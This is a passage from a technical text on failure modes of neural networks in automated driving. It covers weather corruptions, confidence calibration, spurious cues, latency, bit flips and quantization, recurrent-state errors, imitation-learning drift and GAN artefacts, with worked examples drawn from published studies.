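Natural corruptions such as fog and rain change an image by far more than a few grey levels, although, unlike attacks, they are not chosen to exploit the network's weights. Houben and colleagues concluded in 2021 that networks generally withstand neither common corruptions nor attacks. The harm depends on the strength of the corruption. In Smajić's simulated images, the densest fog reduced detection performance by more than half, while in the real fog tested by Mahin and colleagues, the detectors lost 9% to 13% of their score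 on people. A likely explanation is that a simulator can produce fog as dense as the user wants, while real images contain only the fog that the camera car encountered.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, studied how perception errors affected a car's behaviour in simulated cruise control. A YOLO detector estimated the distance to the car ahead, and a second network, LaneNet, estimated the position in the lane. The estimates were less accurate in rain and fog, and in one scene the detector did not detect the car ahead. The method assumes a controller that keeps the car safe as long as the estimates are right, but in 45 scenarios the car became unsafe. When software replaced each estimate with the riskiest situation that could plausibly have produced it, the car stayed safe in 33 of the 45. Because the car had originally become unsafe in all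 of these scenarios, they can't be used to estimate how often rain or fog leads to danger.

### Unjustified confidence

If a network at least reported low confidence whenever it was on unfamiliar ground, later software could discount its answer. The usual way of computing confidence does not ensure this. A classifier first calculates a raw score *z* for each class, and the softmax function converts the raw scores into numbers that sum to 1:

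*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + …).

With two classes, the confidence *p* depends only on the difference *d* between the raw scores: *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*d*)). A difference of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995.

Many networks combine linear layers with piecewise linear activation functions, which makes the whole network piecewise linear with a finite number of pieces. If an input moves away from the training data along a straight line, every raw score eventually changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes share the same rate, the difference between their scores grows without limit and the largest softmax output approaches 1. Confidence therefore tends to rise with distance from the training data. Detectors that apply a logistic function to each class separately have the same problem, because the logistic function is the two-class case of softmax.

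Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image can only be a limited distance from the training data. But nothing in the formula lowers the score for an unfamiliar object. Houben and colleagues mention carnivals and cycling races as events where a car might meet such objects. The network could confidently assign the wrong object class to someone in a carnival costume or, just as easily, confidently classify them as "background".

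Confidence is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers, so that about 80% of the boxes with a score near 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Mahin and colleagues compute as follows:

1. Mark each box as right if it has the correct class and overlaps the labelled object by more than half.
2. Sort the boxes by score into bins of equal width, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
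3. In each bin, take the absolute difference between the share of correct boxes and the average score.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of boxes.

ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ|/*N*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|, where *B*ₘ is the set of boxes in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of boxes, acc is the share of boxes in the bin that are correct, and conf is their average score. Suppose a detector produces 100 boxes that fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 boxes with an average score of 0.9, and 45 of them are correct, so the difference is |0.75 − 0.9| = 0.15. The second has 40 boxes with an average score of 0.3, and 12 of them are correct, so the difference is zero. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

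The YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. Faster R-CNN went from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, and DETR from 0.44 on clear days to 0.58 at night. The DETR result probably reflects poor training as much as the model's design, since its detection score was only half that of Faster R-CNN even on clear days.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak evidence that a detector misses few pedestrians. All three YOLO detectors had a slightly lower ECE at night than on clear days, although they found far fewer people at night. ECE covers only the boxes that a detector produces, so it leaves out any person without a box. Many wrong boxes with low scores can also lower the average, because a score of 0.02 is well calibrated for a box that is almost never right. ECE also uses absolute differences, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

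Calibration matters most where software has to trade one kind of error against another. Taylor and colleagues express this trade-off as λ, the number of false alarms one would accept to avoid one miss. If *p* is the true probability that a box contains a real object, dropping the box has an expected loss of λ*p* and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the software should keep the box if *p* is at least 1/(1 + λ). For λ = 9, the threshold is 0.1. If the scores are wrong, the software trades misses against false alarms at a different rate from the one the engineers chose. Recalibration can repair the scores but does not improve the detection itself. In an experiment by Kuzucu and colleagues that Taylor and colleagues cite, recalibration nearly halved the calibration error in synthetic fog, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

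### Spurious cues and implausible outputs

Training strengthens any feature that helps to predict the labels, whether or not it belongs to the object. If most people in the training images are on zebra crossings, white stripes will tend to raise the pedestrian score, which makes them a spurious cue. The network can then miss someone crossing where there are no stripes, or detect a pedestrian on an empty crossing. A test set doesn't expose the problem if the people in it are on zebra crossings too.

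Texture is the best-known example. Mahin and colleagues summarise work by Geirhos and colleagues, who found that networks that rely on texture cope less well with distribution shift, and that training them to use shape helps. Reflective strips change a person's texture but not their outline, so reliance on texture might partly explain the IIHS results, although track tests can't confirm this.

It is hard to prove that a network uses a spurious cue, because other correlations in the data can affect the results in the same way. In Smajić's simulated images, the detectors performed about 5% better under partly cloudy skies than under clear ones, even though the pedestrians were on the ground. He suspects that some other property of the scenes varied with the sky. A better test is to edit the image, for example by painting over the stripes and leaving the person untouched. If the score then falls,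 the network was using the stripes.

A network can also produce a physically impossible output, because it computes a box's position and size as plain numbers and nothing in the calculation rules out a box of zero width or a pedestrian ten metres tall. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) reports boxes of zero width or height after memory errors, as well as boxes that filled the entire picture. Simple rules catch many of these errors, such as SMIRK's rule that pedestrians cannot be in mid-air, but they miss a false box of ordinary human size standing on the road.

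### Late outputs

Network designs differ widely in how long they take to compute an answer. Smajić recorded the speed of his six detectors on the simulated images. The table converts these speeds into time per image and the distance a car covers in that time at 70 km/h, alongside the share of safety-relevant people each detector found.

| Detector | Time per image | Distance at 70 km/h | People found |
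|---|---|---|---|
| SSD300 | 10 ms | 0.2 m | 68% |
| FCOS | 62 ms | 1.2 m | 87% |
| RetinaNet | 65 ms | 1.3 m | 85% |
| Faster R-CNN | 68 ms | 1.3 m | 89% |
| Keypoint R-CNN | 100 ms | 1.9 m | 89% |
| Mask R-CNN | 248 ms | 4.8 m | 89% |

The fastest detector missed almost a third of the people, so a team that needs speed may have to accept more missed detections. But Mask R-CNN took more than three times as long as Faster R-CNN, partly because it also traces each person's outline, and found hardly any more people. At four images per second, it would also fall well short of the ten that SMIRK requires. The times depend on the computer, so they are useful for comparing designs but do not predict how fast a detector would run in a car.

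A perception network's average processing time can hide occasional late outputs, much as its average error can hide rare misses. Many detectors remove duplicates by comparing candidate boxes in pairs. The number of pairs grows from 4,950 for a hundred candidates to 499,500 for a thousand, so a busy street can take longer to process than an empty one. Attackers can also slow down camera perception and so delay the detection of obstacles, according to work cited by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. Tests of a braking function should therefore measure the longest processing time in the most crowded scenes of the ODD.

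### Bit errors and rounding

All the failures so far can occur on a chip in perfect order. Chips also make errors of their own, when cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage flips a bit in memory. The effect depends heavily on which bit it is. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, and for ordinary values it represents

(−1)^sign × mantissa × 2^(exponent − 127),

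with a mantissa between 1 and 2. The number 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit gives 11111110, or 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) gives the general rule. A flip in exponent bit *j*, counting from zero, multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power 2*ʲ*, while the effect of a mantissa flip stays bounded.

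| Format | Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Last mantissa bit | 0.50000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| 32-bit floating point | Sign bit | −0.5 |
| 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer, in steps of 1/128 | Top bit | −0.5 |

Most weights are close to zero, and the top exponent bit of any number smaller than 2 in size is 0, so flipping that bit always makes the weight larger in size, usually by an enormous factor. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025), a study of a satellite anomaly detection network, also found that the harm depended on which bit flipped. Mantissa flips did no measurable harm, and most of the fatal faults came from flips that turned a value into infinity or "not a number", the code for an undefined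 result.

Qutub and colleagues injected single random bit flips into three object detectors, 50,000 into the weights and 50,000 into intermediate results, and counted the images in which a flip silently changed the number of missed or false objects. This happened in 1.5% to 4.2% of images after a flip in a weight, and in 0.4% to 1.8% after a flip in an intermediate result. These errors were rare but often severe. Corrupted YOLOv3 outputs contained an average of 36 to 333 extra false boxes, depending on the data and the location of the flip, and the average confidence rose from between 0.5 and 0.65 to about 0.99. Faster R-CNN produced almost no false boxes but missed 10% to 33% of the objects it had detected before the flip.

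Average precision, the usual accuracy score, was misleading for both detectors. For YOLOv3 on one dataset, it fell from 89% to 34%, although bit flips had corrupted only about 3% of the images. For Faster R-CNN on the same dataset, faults in intermediate results changed it by less than 0.1%, yet 0.7% of images lost an average of a third of their correct detections. Errors can also persist across frames, because a memory cell that always returns 1 affects every frame. In a single video sequence of 126 frames, such a fault in the top exponent bit of a YOLOv3 weight had a 96% chance of producing a false object that lasted several frames and covered most of the image.

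Zhao and colleagues tested how such faults affect a moving car by running openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, in a simulator. They flipped two bits at a time in the weights of its driving network, because standard error-correcting memory repairs single flips. There were no collisions without faults, and none when they flipped two randomly chosen sign bits. They then searched for the most harmful pairs of bits, mainly exponent and sign bits, and flipped them at dangerous moments, such as when the car was close to the one ahead. In 400 runs, 24.5% ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision.

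The contrast shows that the damage depends heavily on which bits flip, but neither result estimates the danger from cosmic radiation. The random trials flipped only sign bits, so they left out the exponent bits, which do the most damage. The pairs found by searching are the kind an attacker would look for. Standard error-correcting memory also detects a double flip, though it can't repair it, so a real car could raise an alarm or reload the weights, whereas the simulated car kept driving on the corrupted ones.

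Rounding is a smaller but permanent source of error. Developers often quantize a network, converting its weights to 8-bit integers to make it faster and smaller. With weights between −1 and 1, the 256 levels lie about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.004. A unit's output then shifts by at most 0.004 times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs, which follows from the limit derived above for changed inputs by exchanging inputs and weights. One unusually large weight can make the error much larger by widening the range. If a weight of 10 widens it to between −10 and 10, the levels lie about 0.08 apart, and every weight smaller than 0.04 in size rounds to zero.

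Integer weights limit the damage from a flipped bit, as the last row of the table shows, because no flip can take a weight outside the integer range. However, rounding to integers slightly changes the weights used for every image. Most outputs will hardly change, but a person's score may fall from 0.51 to 0.49, which removes their box if the detection threshold is 0.5. The rounded weights are the same on every run, so a team can find these missed detections before release by running the same test images through the original and rounded networks and comparing the boxes one by one.

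## How recurrent networks fail

A recurrent motion predictor can fail in all the ways a feedforward network can, for example through distribution shift or a flipped bit. Its state adds further causes of failure, because each output depends on everything the network has processed since its last reset. An engineer who replays only the frame with the bad forecast may find nothing wrong with that frame.

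### Bad inputs that stay in the state

The simplest useful example of the recurrent update *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) has a single number as its state:

*h*ₜ = 0.9*h*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1*x*ₜ.

If *x*ₜ is a pedestrian's measured speed, *h*ₜ is a running average that gives recent measurements more weight. An error in one measurement shifts *h*ₜ by a tenth of the error, and this shift is multiplied by 0.9 at every later step. At ten steps a second, 35% of the shift remains after one second (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and 12% after two, whereas an error in one frame has no effect on a feedforward detector's output for the next.

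If the tracking software mistakenly moves a box from one pedestrian to another a metre further on, the measured speed for that frame is 10 m/s too high, because the box seems to have moved an extra metre in a tenth of a second. The state rises by 1 m/s, which puts a three-second forecast 3 metres too far along. A second later, after ten correct measurements, the three-second forecast is still about 1 metre too far along, which can be enough to change whether the forecast path crosses the car's.

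A factor of 0.5 for both terms would clear the error faster, leaving 0.1% after a second. But the initial jump would be five times as large, and the state would retain 58% of the random measurement noise instead of 23%. Every fixed factor involves this trade-off, so many recurrent networks compute the factor from the current input, which lets them drop an old state when it no longer fits.

The failures of recurrent networks matter for current designs because state-space models have brought recurrent states back into driving research. These models update their state *h*ₜ with each input *x*ₜ as *h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ, where *A*ₜ and *B*ₜ are matrices that can depend on the input. Their computing time grows linearly with sequence length, while a standard transformer's grows quadratically. *DriveMamba* (2026) uses such a model as the decoder of an end-to-end driving system.

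Reusing old states can make a network perform worse than using none. In *MomADv2*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that computes the car's own path for the next six seconds and can reuse stored results from earlier planning cycles. Without any history, its average collision rate, the share of planned paths that overlap another road user's position in recorded traffic, was 0.92%. The rate rose to 1.01% when the planner merged in all the history, and fell to 0.76% when it used only history that was unbroken, matched the current driving command and fitted the current candidate paths.

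*Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has several of the same authors, explains why stored plans go stale. A stored plan is a prediction rather than an observation, so it preserves the planner's errors and assumptions from when it was made. A plan made during steady acceleration is a poor guide once the car has to brake. The paper compares an older planner, which cannot reject its history as a whole, with a version that can reduce the history's influence. The new version lowered the collision rate from 0.85% to 0.70% on the whole dataset, and from 3.1% to 2.0% at moments when the car was stopping, restarting or clearly changing speed. The larger gain at these moments supports the explanation, although all 189 come from only 16 scenes.

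The collision rate of their final planner rose with more history, from 0.66% with one past cycle to 0.83% with two and 0.87% with four. On another benchmark, Song and colleagues scored best with four past states and lower with six or eight, so the useful length of history depends on the design. They store each planning state before the memory corrects it, so the planner does not repeatedly write its own corrections back into memory.

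### Losing an occluded pedestrian

A person walks behind a parked van and reappears five seconds, or 50 steps, later. A good predictor would keep this person in its state, but training a network to do so is hard. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the error changes when the weight changes. To link the error when the person reappears to the frames before they disappeared, the training algorithm has to trace the gradient back through 50 state updates. In the one-number example, each update multiplies the gradient by the same factor that it applies to the state.

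| Factor per step | After 1 second (10 steps) | After 5 seconds (50 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 117 |

If the training signal is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, only 0.5% of it is left after 50 steps, a problem called the vanishing gradient. The signal from recent frames is far stronger, so the network mostly learns to use those, and its forecast for the hidden person can disappear. If the braking function relies on that forecast, the car may pass the van without slowing down.

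With a factor of 1.1, the gradient explodes to 117 times its original size, and one training sequence can change the weights enough to undo much of what the network had learned. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposes clipping, which scales any gradient above a set length back down to that length. Clipping does not help with vanishing gradients, so the paper adds a separate constraint during training to address them.

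*A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes two other remedies. Truncated backpropagation traces the gradient back only a limited number of steps. This keeps the gradient from exploding, but with a limit of 20 steps, no training signal connects events 50 steps apart. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a widely used type of recurrent network, has a path through its state with a fixed weight of 1, so the gradient neither fades nor grows along that path. Later LSTMs replace this weight with a learned factor between 0 and 1, which lets them clear their state but also allows the gradient to fade again.

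These remedies make it possible for a network to learn long memories but do not ensure that it does. If annotators label only visible people, training penalises a correct forecast for someone behind the van. A team can test for this problem by taking recordings in which a person stays in view, deleting the detections for one, two or five seconds, and checking whether the forecast continues. A network can also fail by keeping a person in memory for too long. The car may then brake unnecessarily for someone who has stopped behind the van or walked away from the road.

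The cause can also be outside the network. In the pedestrian example, the predictor has a separate state for each tracked person. If the tracking software deletes a person's track while they are hidden, it also deletes the state, and the predictor has no history for that person when they reappear.

### Errors at start-up

The state of a new track usually starts at zero. For someone walking steadily at 1.5 m/s, the running average of their speed after *t* steps is 1.5 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ). After half a second it is only 0.6 m/s, so a three-second forecast puts the person 1.8 metres ahead instead of 4.5. The average takes 4.4 seconds to come within 1% of the true speed, and a car at 50 km/h travels 61 metres in that time.

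A trained network can do better than this average. If its training includes errors in the first few outputs, it can learn to correct for a known starting state, here by dividing by 1 − 0.9ᵗ. But training cannot replace missing measurements. A single position is not enough to calculate speed, so when a person steps out between parked cars, the first forecast is largely a guess based on what people usually do there. Software can also discard history it already has, as the software in Uber's test car did before the fatal crash of 2018.

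Common test methods leave out start-up, when a recurrent network has little history to work from. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, gave every predictor two seconds of observed motion before each forecast. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, replayed eight seconds of a recorded drive before their model took control. Such tests can't show how a predictor handles someone who has been in view for only half a second. Repeating them with shorter histories, down to a single frame, would show this.

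Developers can also give a network a separate path to use when it has no history. Liu and colleagues' planner clears its memory when a frame is missing, the scene changes or the frames are out of order, and then plans from the current frame alone.

### Sequences longer than those in training

A ten-second training clip has 100 steps, while an hour of driving has 36,000. The running average settles near the average input however long the drive is, but a state that adds up its inputs, *h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ, can keep growing. With an average input of 0.1, it reaches 10 at the end of the clip and 3,600 after an hour, but training has fitted the final layer only to values up to about 10. Multiplying *h*ₜ₋₁ by a factor of 1, which prevents vanishing gradients, therefore makes this failure more likely.

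In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) studied how language models handle texts longer than those they were trained on. They included state-space models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), and beyond that length the models' predictions often became much worse. In one model, the state's values were spread almost twice as widely at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. The models that failed also depended heavily on the first few tokens, which should hardly matter thousands of tokens later.

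Their explanation is that short training texts, always starting from a zero state, lead the network through only some of the states that it will reach in long texts. To test this, they trained three sizes of model for another 100 steps and changed only the starting state:

- Random noise helped the smallest model slightly and the other two not at all.
- Noise with the same average and spread as real final states helped the two smaller models but not the largest.
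- Final states from other texts worked for all three.

Splitting long texts into chunks and passing the state from one chunk to the next worked about equally well. This is good evidence for the explanation, because realistic starting states were enough without longer texts. After 500 extra training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, models trained on texts of 2,048 tokens could handle texts of 128,000.

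All these experiments used text or artificial token sequences, so they do not show how often a motion predictor fails in this way, but the mechanism does not depend on language. A planner that keeps one state for the whole scene is at greater risk than a predictor that keeps a separate state for each pedestrian, because a pedestrian's state usually lasts only seconds. A predictor that follows the same neighbouring cars through a long traffic jam is also at greater risk.

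Developers could try the same remedy by starting some training clips from the final states of other clips. They could also reset the state regularly, but every reset brings back the start-up errors. Each reset has to return the network to a starting state used in training. When Buitrago Ruiz and Gu started their models from random noise at test time, the first predictions became significantly worse.

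### Compounding errors

Many recurrent predictors compute a path point by point, using each predicted position as the input for the next. If developers supplied the true positions during training, even a small error in the first point gives the network an input unlike its training data. The second point is then likely to be worse, and the error tends to grow with each further point. Errors build up in the same way when a network drives a car, whether it is recurrent or feedforward, because its output changes what the sensors record next.

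Ross and Bagnell derived a limit on the damage for imitation learners, which are models trained to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Let *ε* be the learner's average probability of a mistake per step in situations that the expert encounters, *T* the number of steps, and the cost of each step a number between 0 and 1. Then

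cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + *T*²*ε*.

One factor of *T* arises because each step is another chance for a first mistake, with a total probability of at most *Tε*. The other arises because a mistake can take the car into a situation the expert never encountered, where every remaining step, up to *T* of them, may also go wrong.

With *ε* = 0.001 and ten steps a second, the extra cost is at most 0.1 over one second and 10 over ten seconds, out of a maximum of 100. If the learner returned to familiar situations immediately after each mistake, the extra cost over ten seconds would be only about 0.1. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow with *T*². It is still a worst case, and a car that has drifted 20 centimetres can often steer back.

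Ross and colleagues reduce the growth with a method called DAgger. The learner drives, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner gets into, and developers retrain the learner on all the data collected so far. If the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the extra cost grows roughly in proportion to *T*. On public roads, though, the method requires letting an imperfect model drive and make mistakes.

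### Why imitation alone failed in ChauffeurNet

Waymo's ChauffeurNet avoids this by training on recorded drives with artificial mistakes added. It is a recurrent network that receives a top-down drawing of the road, traffic and intended route. It outputs ten points of the car's future path, 0.2 seconds apart, and adds each one to a memory that it uses to compute the next. The training data covered about 60 days of continuous driving by experts.

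Bansal and colleagues compared versions of the model in a simulator, where the model's outputs moved the car. All versions handled simple cases such as stop signs and red lights. The version trained purely by imitation failed in harder ones:

- **Recovering from a drift.** The car approached a bend off-centre and at an angle. The pure imitation model recovered in none of 20 trials, and the final model in all 20.
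- **Passing a parked car.** The pure imitation model hit the parked car in about half of 20 trials and sometimes got stuck behind it. The final model hit it in 10%, including runs at speeds that may have left no time to get past.

Expert drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of how to get back. In some examples, the developers shifted the car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and computed a smooth path back to the original route. With this change alone, the model recovered in half of the drift trials, those at lower speeds. The recordings contained no collisions, so the final model's training also penalised predicted paths that hit something or left the road. The developers switched off the imitation goal in a random half of the examples.

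When the final model came up behind a much slower car, it tried to overtake in two of 20 trials and grazed the edge of the road. A version that only gave imitation less weight handled this situation better.

Another weakness of imitation arises because the input includes the car's own past positions. An expert who is about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network can predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. This gives the right answer in training, but when the network drives, nothing makes the car start slowing down, so it never stops. For all versions, the developers had already removed the past positions from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other information.

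On 10,000 examples from recorded drives, the pure imitation model had smaller prediction errors than the final model, but it drove much worse. Comparisons with recordings, including the collision rates for the two 2026 planners above, are therefore weak evidence of how a model drives.

### Forecasts that leave the road

Models that predict other vehicles' motion can also rely too much on past positions. Bahari and colleagues altered recorded scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami by bending the road ahead of the vehicle into a single turn, a double turn or a series of waves. They slowed the vehicle where it was going too fast to take the bend. For each model and scene, they searched for the alteration that put the most points of the three-second forecast off the road.

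Two of the three learned models, DATF and WIMP, use recurrent layers to process motion, while LaneGCN uses convolutions. The fourth model is not learned and follows the centre of the lane within the limits of the vehicle's dynamics. The table gives the share of scenes in which at least one forecast point was off the road.

| Model | Recurrent | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
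| DATF | Yes | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | Yes | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | No | 1% | 66% |
| Lane-following rule | No | 0% | 0% |

The carried state is probably not the main cause, since LaneGCN failed about as often as WIMP. The comparison is not quite fair to LaneGCN, because the test used LaneGCN's most probable forecast but used whichever forecast was closest to the true path for the other two models. Bahari and colleagues suspect that in most of the original scenes a vehicle's past motion was enough to predict its path, so the models could perform well without learning much from the shape of the road. When the road bends only ahead of the vehicle, past motion is no longer enough.

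The search deliberately looked for the worst case, so the percentages for altered scenes do not estimate how often the models would fail in traffic. With the mildest bends, LaneGCN's forecast left the road in 8% of scenes. But the researchers also searched maps for similar roads and found real places in New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where the model's forecast left the road. Further training on altered scenes reduced LaneGCN's failure rate from 66% to 46% without reducing its accuracy on the original scenes.

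## How generative adversarial networks fail

Bahari and colleagues used a formula to bend roads, but engineers use GANs for changes that no simple formula can make, such as turning a picture of a sunny street into the same street at night. The generator's errors then become part of the data. Many of these errors result from how GANs are trained.

### The training objective

Let *D*(*x*) be the discriminator's probability that an image *x* is real, and *G*(*z*) the image that the generator makes from random numbers *z*. Both networks train on the same quantity:

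*V* = E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

E is the average over real images in the first term and over random inputs in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise *V* and the generator to lower it, which makes this a minimax objective.

Suppose an image has probability *p* in the real data and *q* among the generated images. It then contributes *p* log *D* + *q* log(1 − *D*) to *V*. The derivative with respect to *D* is *p*/*D* − *q*/(1 − *D*), which is zero at

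*D*ₒₚₜ = *p*/(*p* + *q*).

This optimal discriminator gives 0.75 to an image that is three times as likely in the real data as among the generated images. If the two distributions are the same, it gives 0.5 to every image. Inserting it into *V* gives

*V* = 2 JSD − log 4,

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. With *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2 and sums over all possible images,

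JSD = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*).

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.693, for distributions that do not overlap. Training the generator against an optimal discriminator means reducing this divergence.

### Vanishing gradients and endless cycles

If all real data sit at the point 0 on a line and all generated data sit at the point θ, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is 0.693 whether θ is 100 or 0.01, and it is zero only when θ is 0. Because the divergence is constant for all nonzero θ, its gradient there is zero and gives training no direction in which to move θ.

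Real images come close to this situation. A colour image of 1920 × 1208 pixels consists of almost seven million numbers. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can reach only a thin surface in that space, and this surface will hardly overlap with the real images. A good discriminator can then separate the two almost perfectly. If its output *D* is the logistic function of a raw score *s*, the derivative of log(1 − *D*) with respect to *s* is −*D*. The training signal is therefore weakest for the least convincing images, and at *D* = 0.001 it is only a five-hundredth as strong as at *D* = 0.5.

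Developers commonly train the generator to raise log *D* instead. The derivative is then 1 − *D*, or 0.999 for the same image. This keeps the signal strong, but the generator no longer minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Developers can also replace the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated data would have to move to match the real data. On the line this distance is |θ|, which has a slope everywhere except at 0.

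Training can also fail to converge even when the gradients are strong. In a simple example, one player changes a number *a* to lower the product *ab*, while the other changes *b* to raise it. The equilibrium is *a* = *b* = 0. If both players move simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, *a*² + *b*² grows by 1% per step, so the pair (*a*, *b*) spirals outwards. If they take turns, the pair circles the equilibrium without converging to it.

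Many GANs converge well enough in practice, but their training losses don't reliably show when to stop, because one network's loss rises as the other improves. Xu, Souly and Brahma (2021), in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, picked the best version of their GAN by eye. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, trained two GANs to make simulated traffic scenes look real and kept three versions of each, from about 10%, 50% and 90% of the training time. Only one of the six versions, a late one, produced images on which a vehicle detector's errors showed no significant difference from its errors on real images. A safety team should therefore record which version of a generator produced which images.

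### How a rare case disappears

Mode collapse is the loss of data modes, which are clusters of similar cases such as pedestrians at night. If the discriminator gives 0.6 to sunny streets and 0.5 to wet ones, the generator can lower *V* by producing only sunny streets. The discriminator then adapts, and the generator may switch to wet streets without ever covering both. An engineer would notice such a severe collapse at a glance, but the loss of a single rare mode is much harder to notice, and training does little to prevent it.

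Suppose pedestrians at night make up 1% of the real data. A generator reproduces everything else in the right proportions but never produces a pedestrian at night. For the missing mode, *p* = 0.01, *q* = 0 and *m* = 0.005. For everything else, *p* = 0.99, *q* = 1 and *m* = 0.995. The divergence is

½ [0.01 log 2 + 0.99 log(0.99/0.995)] + ½ log(1/0.995) ≈ 0.0035 nats,

or half a percent of the maximum of 0.693. A fairly harmless error costs almost as much. If half of the real scenes are cloudy and the generator makes 58% of its scenes cloudy, the divergence is 0.0032 nats.

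The generator also gets almost no information about what is missing. If 1% of real images show a pedestrian at night and the generator produces no such images, the optimal discriminator gives those real images a score of 1, but the generator's gradient comes only from images it has produced. Their optimal score is 0.99/1.99, or about 0.497, instead of the 0.5 they would get if nothing were missing. Training also uses small batches, and with 64 real images in each, about 53% of batches contain no pedestrian at night (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53).

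Xu and colleagues also note that GANs cannot represent some low-probability regions of a distribution, which often contain the cases engineers want more data on. Translating existing images limits this problem because the input image determines the layout of the scene. But the style can still collapse, giving every night scene the same street lighting and dry road.

Engineers can check for a known mode by counting how often it appears in generated images. If its true share is 1%, there is only a 5% chance that 300 images would contain no example. Counting does not help with a mode that nobody has thought to look for.

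### Changed content under an unchanged label

Keeping the original boxes on a translated night image is only correct if the GAN changes the light and leaves the objects alone.

CycleGAN, a widely used image translator, learns from unpaired sets of day and night images. One generator translates day images to night, and another translates night images to day. Besides the adversarial losses, training penalises the average pixel difference between a day image and the same image after translation to night and back. This "cycle consistency" is meant to preserve the content, but it protects small objects poorly. A pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels covers 0.04% of a 1920 × 1208 image, so erasing that person hardly affects the average. Xu and colleagues gave pixels on vehicles ten times the weight of background pixels. The score of a detector trained on the resulting images rose only from 0.445 to 0.455,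 a gain smaller than the typical spread between repeated runs in their other experiments.

A CycleGAN can make an object invisible in the converted image and still restore it when converting back. In *Automated Selection of High-Quality Synthetic Images for Data-Driven Machine Learning*, Horn and Janssen (2021) used a CycleGAN to convert photos of traffic signs into cartoon signs on a plain background, and back again. The cartoon background looked almost uniform, but tiny variations in it encoded the original surroundings, so the other generator could restore them. The same mechanism could hide a pedestrian in a night image, although this example involves only traffic signs.

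The adversarial loss can train a day-to-night image translator to remove or add objects. If visible pedestrians are rarer in the real night images than in the day images, erasing some of them lowers the translator's loss because its output then looks more like the real night images. If trucks are more common in the night images, adding trucks has the same effect.

Researchers have found several examples of GANs changing the content of images. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) tested TACTIC, a tool that uses a GAN to change the weather in real street images. In its rain and daytime snow images, no cars were recognisable, although the labels still marked them. The median overlap between labelled and detected car pixels was 10% in these two conditions and 80% to 90% in the other three. These figures do not fit the paper's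 overall results for TACTIC, in which only 5% of images score below 69%, so the overall results may leave some images out. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021) shows a generated street scene with an artefact that looks almost like a stop sign.

The consequences depend on what the GAN changed and how engineers use the image.

| Change | If the image is used for training | If the image is used for testing |
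|---|---|---|
| Person erased, box remains | The detector learns to report people where there are none | The test counts a miss although nobody is visible |
| Person added, no box | The detector learns to ignore people | The test counts a correct detection as false |
| Person altered, for example made brighter | The detector learns the wrong appearance | The test can hide a real weakness |

### Three routes to a hazard

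A GAN's errors can contribute to an accident if the GAN produces training or test data, or if it runs in the car.

| Route | Output errors | Effects | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
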